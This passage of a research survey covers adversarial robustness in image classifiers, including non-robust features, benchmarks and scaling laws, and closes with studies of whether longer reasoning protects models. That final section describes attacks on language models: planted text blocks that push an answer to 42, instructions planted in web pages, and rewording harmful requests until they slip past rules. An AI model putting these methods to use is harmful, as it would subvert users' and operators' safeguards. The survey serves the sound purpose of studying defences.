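Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the fragile patterns from the training pictures. For each picture, they took an unrelated one and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained model responded to it as it did to the original. They gave the altered picture the original's label, then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures without attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the adversarially trained one.

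| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, filtered by an adversarially trained model | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, filtered by an ordinary model | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network and training method in the third row were ordinary, and only the images differed. That result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which fragility comes entirely from how networks are built or trained. Filtering the data also gave much less robustness than adversarial training does, so it is not an adequate replacement.

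### Does an attack leave the data distribution?

The new classifier, trained on the mislabelled set, recognised real frogs in clean pictures, so the attacks must have added patterns that go with frogs in ordinary photographs. Under the domain account, attacked pictures are simply unlike the training data, and the first model merely happens to answer "frog" for some of them. Training on such pictures should have taught the new classifier nothing about clean ones.

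Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill*. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attacks also carried faint traces of robust features, and tested this with a linear model that could use only such features. When trained on the random-label set, the model classified 23.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so part of the 63.3% probably doesn't come from fragile patterns. When trained on the fixed-partner set, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the 43.7% result, which is the more reliable of the two.

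Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that at each step pushed the target network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks, trained on the same data, on the right one. At a budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

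Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-partner experiment. A classifier trained on the new attacks scored 2.5% on clean pictures with correct labels and gave the partner's name 75.9% of the time, so it had learned the visible objects under the wrong names. The new attacks exploited quirks of one particular network and contained no patterns worth learning. Even with ordinary PGD at 8/255, the classifier in this replication gave the partner's name more often (40.4%) than the correct one (23.7%), so how strongly the fragile patterns outweigh the visible objects depends on the attack settings.

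Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that both kinds of attack exist. Their original claim was only that useful fragile patterns account for some of the vulnerability, enough that fixing ordinary faults such as overfitting would not eliminate it. They also argue that the failure of Nakkiran's attacks to transfer between networks supports their view. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so an attack that uses those patterns should work on all of them, while one that uses a single network's quirk should not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls attacks that use quirks "adversarial bugs".

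*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the fragile patterns are small pieces of things people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which predict the class well but are easy to alter.

The domain account needs correcting, but it need not be abandoned. A picture with the shape of a dog and the faint patterns of a frog combines two features that each occur in clean photographs but hardly ever occur together. The model has learned both, but ordinary training gave it no basis for choosing between them when they conflict. Adversarial training supplies such pictures and labels them by shape. A picture can fall outside the model's experience even when a small ε keeps its colour values close to the original's, because a change of 2/255 per value is enough for an attacker to reverse patterns that the model relies on.

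### How much data robustness takes

Fragile weights can also come from too few examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a dataset in which each example has d inputs. Each input is a fixed value of size about 1, multiplied by the label, plus noise of order d^(1/4). With 10,000 inputs, the noise is of order 10. A single training example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy, because the noise averages out over so many inputs.

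The linear formula shows roughly why robustness takes more. Write σ for the size of the noise, and suppose a learner sets the weights to the average of n examples, each multiplied by its label. Each weight is then the true signal plus leftover noise of about σ/√n. On a new example the noise mostly cancels and the margin is about d. In ‖w‖₁ the noise cannot cancel, because the sum takes absolute values, so ‖w‖₁ is about dσ/√n for as long as noise dominates the weights. The threshold m/‖w‖₁ is therefore about √n/σ. To withstand a budget ε, the learner needs

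n ≈ ε²σ² ≈ ε²√d

examples, leaving out constants. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm of any kind can do much better. With fewer examples than this, by a factor of about log d, robust accuracy is no better than a coin toss.

Their experiments are consistent with the theory. An adversarially trained network fitted the attacked CIFAR-10 training images but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. The decline that Rice and colleagues later named robust overfitting is another sign of this gap between training and test accuracy.

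The result depends heavily on the kind of data. If every input value is exactly +1 or −1, a classifier can round each value it receives to the nearer of the two. This undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one training example is enough again. MNIST digits are nearly black and white. Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed rounding-like layer at the front of an MNIST network and, without adversarial training, came close to the best robust accuracy then known at ε = 0.1. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, so good results on MNIST are weak evidence of robustness on photographs. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) likewise reports that the extra data needed for robustness varies with the distribution.

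### What gradient training settles on

Two groups have proved that ordinary training can choose a fragile network even when a robust one exists and fits the data equally well.

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) treat each input as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, a common model of images and sound. They prove that in a two-layer network, ordinary training gives many neurons a large weight on a single pattern and a tiny weight on nearly all the others. The tiny weights, which they call a dense mixture, build up because each training step moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average, and every pattern correlates with it slightly.

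Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, and a neuron has weight 1 on its own pattern and 0.005 on each of the others. In a clean picture with ten active patterns of strength 1, the small weights add at most 0.05 to the neuron's input, which is harmless. An attack that adds every pattern at strength 0.01 raises the input through these weights by about 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.5, half of what the neuron's own pattern contributes at strength 1.

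In this setting, ordinary training reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy and nearly zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training then removes the mixtures and leaves the main part of each neuron almost unchanged, which Allen-Zhu and Li call feature purification. They prove that training against a simple one-step attack protects the network from every attack of the same size. In practice one-step training achieves much less, as catastrophic overfitting shows. The proof also starts from a network already trained in the ordinary way, whereas most developers start from random weights.

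They also looked for purification in real networks on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised a ResNet-34's robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%, while its clean accuracy, initially over 80%, stayed above 65%. Most of its neurons' weights barely changed direction. This agrees with the theory, but it can't show that the small part that changed was a dense mixture of the kind in the proof.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) builds on the known tendency of gradient training to move towards solutions that separate the examples with small weights once the network has fitted its training set. In a linear classifier this improves robustness, because smaller weights for the same score mean a greater distance to the boundary. In a two-layer network it can reduce robustness. A network can be made robust by using a separate neuron for each training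 example, but this takes more total weight than having each neuron respond to many examples.

Their theorem covers training examples that are nearly at right angles to one another and all have length √d, where d is the input dimension. With d = 10,000, each example has length 100, and a robust network exists that withstands any change of length up to about 25. But if the number of examples grows in proportion to d, gradient training finds networks that fail under a change whose length stays below some constant, however large d becomes. The same change, added or subtracted, works on every training example. It is a scaled sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label, so it doesn't depend on the network's starting weights and will transfer between networks.

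The proof's main limit is that the dataset must have fewer examples than the network has inputs. CIFAR-10 has about sixteen times as many training pictures as inputs, and photographs are nowhere near at right angles to one another. In experiments on larger artificial datasets, the same change still flipped nearly all the labels, but the proof doesn't cover those datasets. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) examines the same tendency in the same kind of network, and describes how it helps on new clean data but harms robustness.

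### Superposition

More recent work looks inside the network for the small overlapping weights. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them. The directions that stand for different features then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network reads feature j as

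aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

On a clean picture few features are active, and the sum of their overlaps is small. An attacker can nudge many features at once so that the overlaps add up, much as the attack on a linear classifier adds up small changes to pixels.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks where they could compute the best attack in advance. PGD found nearly the same attack, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. When two networks had learned the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with only 5% when the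 arrangements were unrelated.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues reduced the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier to two dimensions for its ten classes. The overlaps between classes then predicted the effects of attacks on the other classes well (a correlation of 0.89), but the classifier got only 58.7% of clean images right. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap between the classes therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate network, although overlaps in earlier layers may matter more.

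Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that superposition may be the main cause. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. This would explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean inputs, since a network with less superposition can represent fewer features. They also suggest that the attacks in the mislabelled-picture experiment work by activating mixtures of features that are useful in themselves, so a new classifier can learn from them.

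For a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training changes superposition, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a few features at a time, and these reconstructed it better when the network had been adversarially trained. Less superposition would produce that result, but other effects of the training might too. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network fragile. It can't be necessary, because in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof ordinary training yields a fragile network even though the patterns are all at right angles and don't outnumber the dimensions.

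### Simple models and real networks

These theories differ on whether more clean data would make ordinary training robust. In the dataset of Schmidt and colleagues, the learner needs more data. In those of Tsipras and colleagues and of Allen-Zhu and Li, even unlimited data leaves the ordinary model fragile. All three results are correct, because each concerns a different invented dataset. Such proofs establish that a cause is possible, and they can refute a general claim, such as that fragility always comes from overfitting, but they don't show how much each cause contributes in a network trained on photographs, where several probably act at once.

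The proofs describe how the threshold changes with the number of inputs but don't specify the constants, so nobody can use them to calculate whether a particular image classifier will fail at 1/255 or at 8/255. Finding out requires attacking the classifier. The figure of 4/255 in the linear example came from weights and a margin chosen for illustration.

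## Image classifiers with and without adversarial training

Real image classifiers without adversarial training fail at changes far smaller than the 4/255 in the linear example. Dong and colleagues looked for the smallest change to each test picture that would cause an error in a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and 92.6% clean accuracy. For half of the pictures, a change of about 0.5/255 was enough, which is smaller than an image file can store. For a network trained on PGD attacks, causing errors on half of the pictures took a change of about 7.7/255.

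A comparison like this uses the same test pictures, ε and attack on both models to isolate the effect of training. The architectures often differ too, as they did here. The undefended network was a ResNet-56, and the adversarially trained one was a WideResNet, which is wider and has many more weights. The choice of attack matters more than this difference in architecture, which probably contributes little to a gap this large, since undefended WideResNets also fail completely at 8/255.

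### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A tester using PGD must choose the step size and the number of steps and restarts, and a poor choice makes a defence look better than it is. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings on every model. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists them as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square Attack.

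The two APGD attacks are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size. APGD-CE increases the usual training loss, but when a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss can become too small to guide the attack. APGD-DLR therefore uses a loss built from ratios between the model's class scores, which stays useful however large the scores are. FAB looks for the smallest change to the picture that alters the model's answer. Square Attack recolours square patches at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. It uses no gradients, so it can find errors even when the model's gradients are useless. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

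In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate attacks on an example model with 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. The model classified 46 correctly without an attack and 29 under plain PGD, for a robust accuracy of 58%. APGD-CE fooled it on 19 of the 46 and APGD-DLR on one more, which left 26 correct, or 52%, before FAB and Square Attack had run.

Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, and according to the *RobustBench* paper, almost every result was worse than the original publication had reported. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. AutoAttack misses some adversarial inputs, so its score is an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy. *Auto-ART* mentions a later method that beat it on 16 of 20 defences.

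RobustBench is a public leaderboard of AutoAttack scores. It admits only models that give the same answer every time, have gradients that are generally not zero, and do not run an optimisation loop while answering. Croce and colleagues argue that defences breaking these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Anyone may also submit an adaptive attack against a listed model, and the ranking uses the lowest accuracy found so far. One model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but is now listed at 73.10%, just behind the leader, because an adaptive attack lowered its accuracy further.

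The table gives some of the leaderboard's scores from the spring of 2026.

| Dataset and ε | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
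| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

A score of zero is worse than random guessing, which would get a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures right. An attacker can push the score below chance by choosing a separate change for each picture, designed to move the model away from its current answer.

The two ResNet-50s are the most direct comparison in the table because they have the same architecture. Swin-L is a newer kind of network with nearly eight times as many weights, so adversarial training may have lowered its accuracy on clean pictures even though it still beats the undefended ResNet-50 on them. On CIFAR-10, a model from Rice and colleagues, trained on plain PGD attacks and stopped early, scores 53.42%, almost the same as TRADES. This supports their view that early stopping explained much of TRADES's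 apparent advantage.

The top CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard dates from 2024. Bunzel (2026) compares the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones in *VanillaBench* and notes that RobustBench has no model newer than that year.

### Accuracy as the budget grows

Accuracy at 8/255 is only one point on the curve of accuracy against ε. To draw the whole curve, Dong and colleagues searched for the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded on each picture. They tried a smaller ε after a success and a larger one after a failure, with 20 gradient steps each time for white-box attacks. The curve shows the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly at each ε. It starts at clean accuracy when ε is zero and crosses 50% at the median of the smallest successful ε values.

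The table gives that crossing point and the accuracy at 8/255 for the undefended ResNet-56 and the PGD-trained WideResNet. The crossing points are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

| Attack | Undefended: ε at 50% accuracy | Undefended: accuracy at 8/255 | PGD-trained: ε at 50% accuracy | PGD-trained: accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 1.3/255 | 21.6% | 9.9/255 | 56.0% |
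| Repeated gradient steps | 0.5/255 | 0.0% | 7.7/255 | 48.3% |
| Queries only (NATTACK) | 0.5/255 | 0.0% | 7.7/255 | 48.6% |
| Queries only (NES) | 1.0/255 | 0.0% | 12.2/255 | 65.5% |
| Transfer, repeated steps | 12.5/255 | 70.3% | 14.0/255 | 70.2% |

Under an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, the undefended model's accuracy falls from 92.6% to 50% within a budget of half a colour step and reaches zero by 8/255. The PGD-trained model starts lower, at 87.3%, but needs about fifteen times as large a budget to fall to 50%. Its accuracy also eventually reaches zero, as does that of all eight CIFAR-10 models in the comparison.

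The undefended model is more accurate on clean images, but the adversarially trained model overtakes it before the perturbation budget reaches 0.5/255, a change too small for an image file to store. So against a thorough white-box attacker, there is hardly any realistic budget above zero at which the undefended model is the better choice.

Curves for two adversarially trained models can also cross. TRADES was ahead of the PGD-trained model at an ε of about 13/255 and behind it at about 38/255. Dong and colleagues conclude that a ranking at one value of ε may not hold at another. The same is true of the RobustBench leaderboard's ranking.

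A tight limit on attack compute gives an undefended model slightly more protection. A single gradient step at 8/255 leaves it with 21.6% accuracy, about twice the accuracy of guessing, but repeated steps reduce this to zero. The attacker doesn't need gradients. NATTACK uses the model's outputs to estimate where to look for adversarial inputs, and it did just as well as repeated gradient steps with at most 20,000 queries. A company may be able to delay such an attack by limiting queries.

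### Changes that nobody aims

Undefended models do much better on image changes that weren't designed to fool them. RobustBench also tests models on CIFAR-10-C, a set of images corrupted by noise, blur, fog and similar effects. The undefended WideResNet that scores zero under AutoAttack classifies 73.46% of these images correctly on average, even though many of the corruptions alter an image far more visibly than an 8/255 attack does.

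Adversarial training has mixed effects on accuracy when images are corrupted. On 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for the undefended model and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. They add that adversarial training helps on average across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions. On the ImageNet version of the test, however, an undefended ResNet-50 scores 39.48% and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 scores 36.09%.

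Larger models cope better with such changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured how often random perturbations, masks and common picture faults made image models err, and fitted a line to the results:

attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

Each tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by about 13 percentage points. The rate was close to 50% for small models such as ResNet-50 and under 15% for DINOv2-G, one of the largest. The paper calls size a fundamental advantage against adversarial attacks, but this claim goes beyond its evidence, because none of the image changes used to find this trend were made using a gradient. A large model could recognise far more foggy pictures than a small one and still score zero under AutoAttack.

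### Attackers without the weights

In the table above, the undefended model keeps 70.3% accuracy under transfer attacks at 8/255, but this result depends on the surrogate, the model the attacker uses to build the adversarial input. Dong and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate, TRADES, for nearly all their targets, because attacks built on the other models rarely worked against the two strongest models.

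*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) shows how much this choice of surrogate matters. Attacks on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 succeeded about 35 percentage points more often on average when the surrogates had ordinary training than when they were adversarially trained. The 70.3% therefore probably overstates what an undefended model can withstand.

Their first experiment compared 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50s, one undefended and one adversarially trained, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures at 4/255. The surrogates all had ordinary training. Three attacks did best against the undefended model:

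- LGV collects many slightly different versions of its surrogate and attacks them in turn. It succeeded 90.1% of the time without sending the target a single query.
- TREMBA learns from its surrogates what useful changes look like, then uses queries to search among them. It succeeded 89.6% of the time.
- BASES attacks ten surrogates at once and uses the target's replies to decide how much weight each should get. It succeeded 81.1% of the time.

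Only two of the 13 attacks did not get above 40%. One applies the same change to every picture, and the other uses only the target's final label. So an undefended model can withstand some weak black-box attacks, but keeping its weights secret gives little protection against stronger ones.

Among attacks without access to the weights, Square Attack, which uses only queries and no surrogate, did best against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, succeeding 16% of the time. LGV, TREMBA and BASES each succeeded less than 4% of the time. The full AutoAttack, which has access to the weights, succeeded 44% of the time. This model therefore resists attackers without that access much better than its RobustBench score might suggest.

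Giving the attacks more queries or steps did not close the gap between the two ResNet-50s. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the query budgets of BASES and TREMBA, both remained far less successful against the adversarially trained model. Running the transfer attacks for five times as many steps raised their success rates by at most about three percentage points. Raising ε to 16/255 had a larger effect and narrowed the gap.

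An attacker who suspects adversarial training can switch to an adversarially trained surrogate, and RobustBench offers dozens for download. When Djilani and colleagues tried this against a robust Swin-L, the success rate of BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, and that of a transfer attack called GHOST rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. Even the best attack still failed on about seven images in eight. They attribute the gain to the models' gradients, which they found point in more similar directions when both models have been adversarially trained.

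### How far scale carries the method

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% (Mądry and colleagues) to nearly 74% in about six years. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) produced the current best model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, where they studied how much larger models and more data could improve the same method's results.

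They answered with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Developers of language models had already used such laws to decide how to spend a fixed amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million pictures. Each network trained on ten-step PGD attacks at 8/255 with the TRADES loss. They then measured the loss on CIFAR-10 test pictures under a 40-step attack and fitted

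L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and dataset.

CIFAR-10 is far too small for this, so nearly all of the data had to come from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues made seven datasets of different quality, using three generators and varying the number of steps each took to produce a picture. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that is zero when the two match. FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst dataset to 1.65 for the best.

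The fit had two stages. Forty runs on the best set determined the main constants, and runs on three other sets then determined how B and E grow as quality falls. The formula predicted the losses well for two more sets not used in the fit. Two other fitting methods led to similar conclusions.

According to the formula, the model and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the data is good. With the worst data, a simpler fit assigned most extra compute to a larger model, because more poor pictures add little. By this standard, the previous leader had too many parameters and too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute on a network less than a third its size and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their best model, the present leader, used more compute and 300 million different synthetic pictures.

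### What synthetic data contributed

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require many more training examples than clean accuracy does. An image generator can supply new examples throughout training.

RobustBench lists several models with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which give a rough idea of the gain from synthetic training images. A 2020 model trained without extra data has 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. A 2021 model trained on 100 million synthetic images has 88.74% and 66.10%, and a 2023 model trained on 50 million images from a better generator has 93.25% and 70.69%. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so the synthetic images may not account for the whole gain. But both accuracies rose together, and the 2023 model did better than the 2021 model with half as many images. This agrees with the scaling law, in which quality matters as well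 as quantity.

Real images may be almost unnecessary for adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on synthetic images, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy, beating the previous best, although the image generators had learned from real images.

### The predicted ceiling

The scaling law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their leading model took a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

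The 10³⁰ estimate is a very long extrapolation from experiments that together used a little over 10²² operations, so a small error in a fitted exponent could change it by a large factor. It also assumes a fixed method, with WideResNets, ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss. A more efficient training method or a better architecture would reduce the compute needed. The safest reading is that larger runs of the present method will not reach the target.

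Bartoldson and colleagues used human labellers to estimate what a perfect model could score. AutoAttack had fooled the leading model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and later the clean originals. On average, their accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. If they would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, which nobody tested, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%.

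Some attacked pictures no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In about two fifths of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, and many of these pictures clearly show an object of the wrong class. The other invalid pictures no longer showed a clear object.

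A well-aimed change within a budget of 8/255 can make a blurred horse in a CIFAR-10 picture look like something else to a person, because the picture is only 32 pixels wide, though the same budget would not make a sharp photograph of a panda look like a gibbon. This happens mainly when the attacked model is robust, because the attacker then has to alter what the picture appears to show. An undefended model usually errs after a change of half a colour step, which is far too small for a person to notice.

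Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the leading model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. A wide gap remains, so mislabelled pictures account for only part of the model's failures. The estimate for people comes from only three members of one research team, and the attacks were aimed at the model, not at them. The close match between the 90.46% figure and the scaling law's ceiling could also be partly luck, because the extrapolation is long.

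Invalid pictures may also affect training, since attacked training pictures keep their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues found in preliminary results that attacks used during training also produced invalid pictures.

Work since 2025 has not clearly changed this outlook. No newer model has displaced the leader on RobustBench, although a stronger one could exist outside it. Recent progress includes *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which adds a component that strengthens some of a network's internal signals and weakens others. On CIFAR-10, this raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy under a set of attacks by 4.99 percentage points, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. The gain is useful for a small network but still leaves a large gap to human performance.

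### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy, but not what an ordinary model would have scored. Bunzel added this figure for 186 models on RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points lower their clean accuracy is on average, first against an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture and then against the best ordinary model on record. The last column covers only the ten most robust models in each test.

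| Test | All models, against similar architecture | All models, against best ordinary model | Ten most robust, against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

The first column gives the closest estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, since the best ordinary models often have newer architectures and far more training data. It is still approximate, because for about half of the models Bunzel found no published score for an ordinary version of exactly the same architecture and used a related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points. All the ImageNet matches are exact, so the 8.5-point gap is the most reliable figure in that column. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gaps may understate the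 loss, because about a quarter of the robust models had extra training data that most ordinary models of the same design did not have.

On ImageNet, the standard ResNet-50 classifies 76.5% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 64.0% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model therefore makes about 50% more mistakes on these images. A company that rarely faces attackers might reasonably choose the standard model.

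Adversarial training now lowers clean accuracy by less than it used to. The adversarially trained ImageNet models of 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, and those of 2024 averaged 77.4%, while the best ordinary model improved only from 87.5% to 91.0%. On easy tasks the loss can now be small. The leading defended model on CIFAR-10 is only 1.1 points below RobustBench's undefended model, although the defended model is a much larger network trained on far more data. The loss is still large on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Tsipras and colleagues proved that some trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable on their artificial dataset, but the improvement since 2019 suggests that part of the loss on photographs came from limited data and small networks.

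Some developers recover clean accuracy by combining a robust model with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, a mixture called MixedNUTS has 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the most robust single model. But when Djilani and colleagues attacked an ImageNet version of the mixture, several black-box attacks succeeded more often than they did against models with plain adversarial training and much lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They suspect the ordinary model in the mixture is the cause, because attacks built on ordinary surrogate models transfer to it.

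## Models that read images and text, and whether reasoning can replace adversarial training

Many newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. If longer reasoning protected models from attacks, developers might not need adversarial training, which is expensive and covers only the kinds of attack the developers thought of. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, using two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with no adversarial training for the tasks in question.

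### Reasoning against attacks in text

One test gave the model an arithmetic problem and a block of text that the prompt told it to ignore. The attacker could write anything in the block and wanted the model to answer 42, so one attack filled the block with worked examples that all ended in 42. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Attacks that planted instructions in web pages showed a similar pattern. Forty human testers needed 11.0 attempts on average to get forbidden content at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between hardly differed.

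Reasoning helped much less when the rule was vague. An attacker could reword a harmful request until an answer no longer clearly broke the rules, and more reasoning did not prevent this. Attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of prompts where the model reasoned longest than on typical prompts, except at the lowest reasoning level.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models also benefit from longer reasoning. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions when it could reason for 100 tokens and about 75% when it could use 16,000. Refusals of harmful requests stayed about the same. These results count only the final answer. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the unwanted content appeared in the reasoning, and by that measure the robustness of another model, R1-Qwen-14B, fell from about 90% at 100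 tokens to under 20% at 16,000. Unwanted content in the reasoning matters if the attacker can read it, or if the model can use tools while it reasons.

### Reasoning against attacked pictures

Zaremba and colleagues also tested o1-v, a version of o1 that reads images, on a set of attacked images called Attack-Bard. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time at first and, according to McDonald and colleagues, still 39% of the time at the highest reasoning effort shown.

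Some of this modest gain may come from better general accuracy rather than robustness. Zaremba and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a successful attack, so both figures include pictures that the model would have got wrong anyway. More reasoning also improved the model's accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

The attacks were not especially strong either, since they were old transfer attacks that nobody had adapted to o1-v. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, made them within a budget of 16/255, mainly by pushing the pictures' features in three public image encoders away from those of the originals. (An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers for another model to use.) When they showed 100 of these pictures to commercial chatbots, Google's Bard got the main object wrong in 22% of them and OpenAI's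 GPT-4V in 45%.

### The hypothesis

McDonald and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference between text and pictures. Extra computation protects a model by helping it follow an instruction that would defeat the attack, such as "ignore this block". The model can do this only if it processes the input correctly. A planted sentence is still ordinary text, but an attacked picture may corrupt the model's representation of the input, in which case longer reasoning starts from wrong information.

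They hypothesise that extra computation at answering time helps more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked data. For example, a model that has learned to follow instructions and has separately trained on attacked pictures may be able to combine the two, even if its training never paired a protective instruction with an attacked picture. The hypothesis extends the domain account from training to answering.

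If the hypothesis is right, an adversarially trained model should gain more from the same extra computation than an undefended one, widening the gap between them. If reasoning could replace adversarial training, the undefended model should catch up instead.

### Three models

The main tests use three models with the same basic design, in which a language model reads the output of an image encoder along with the user's text.

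The undefended LLaVA-v1.5 uses an encoder called CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions.

FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 has the same language model but a more robust encoder, from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*. They started from CLIP and trained it to minimise

max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the new one. The training moves the new encoder's features for an attacked picture x′ towards the original encoder's features for the clean picture x. It needs no labels, and the language model needs no retraining because the features of clean pictures change little. Two passes through ImageNet were enough, and took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. McDonald and colleagues used the version trained at 2/255.

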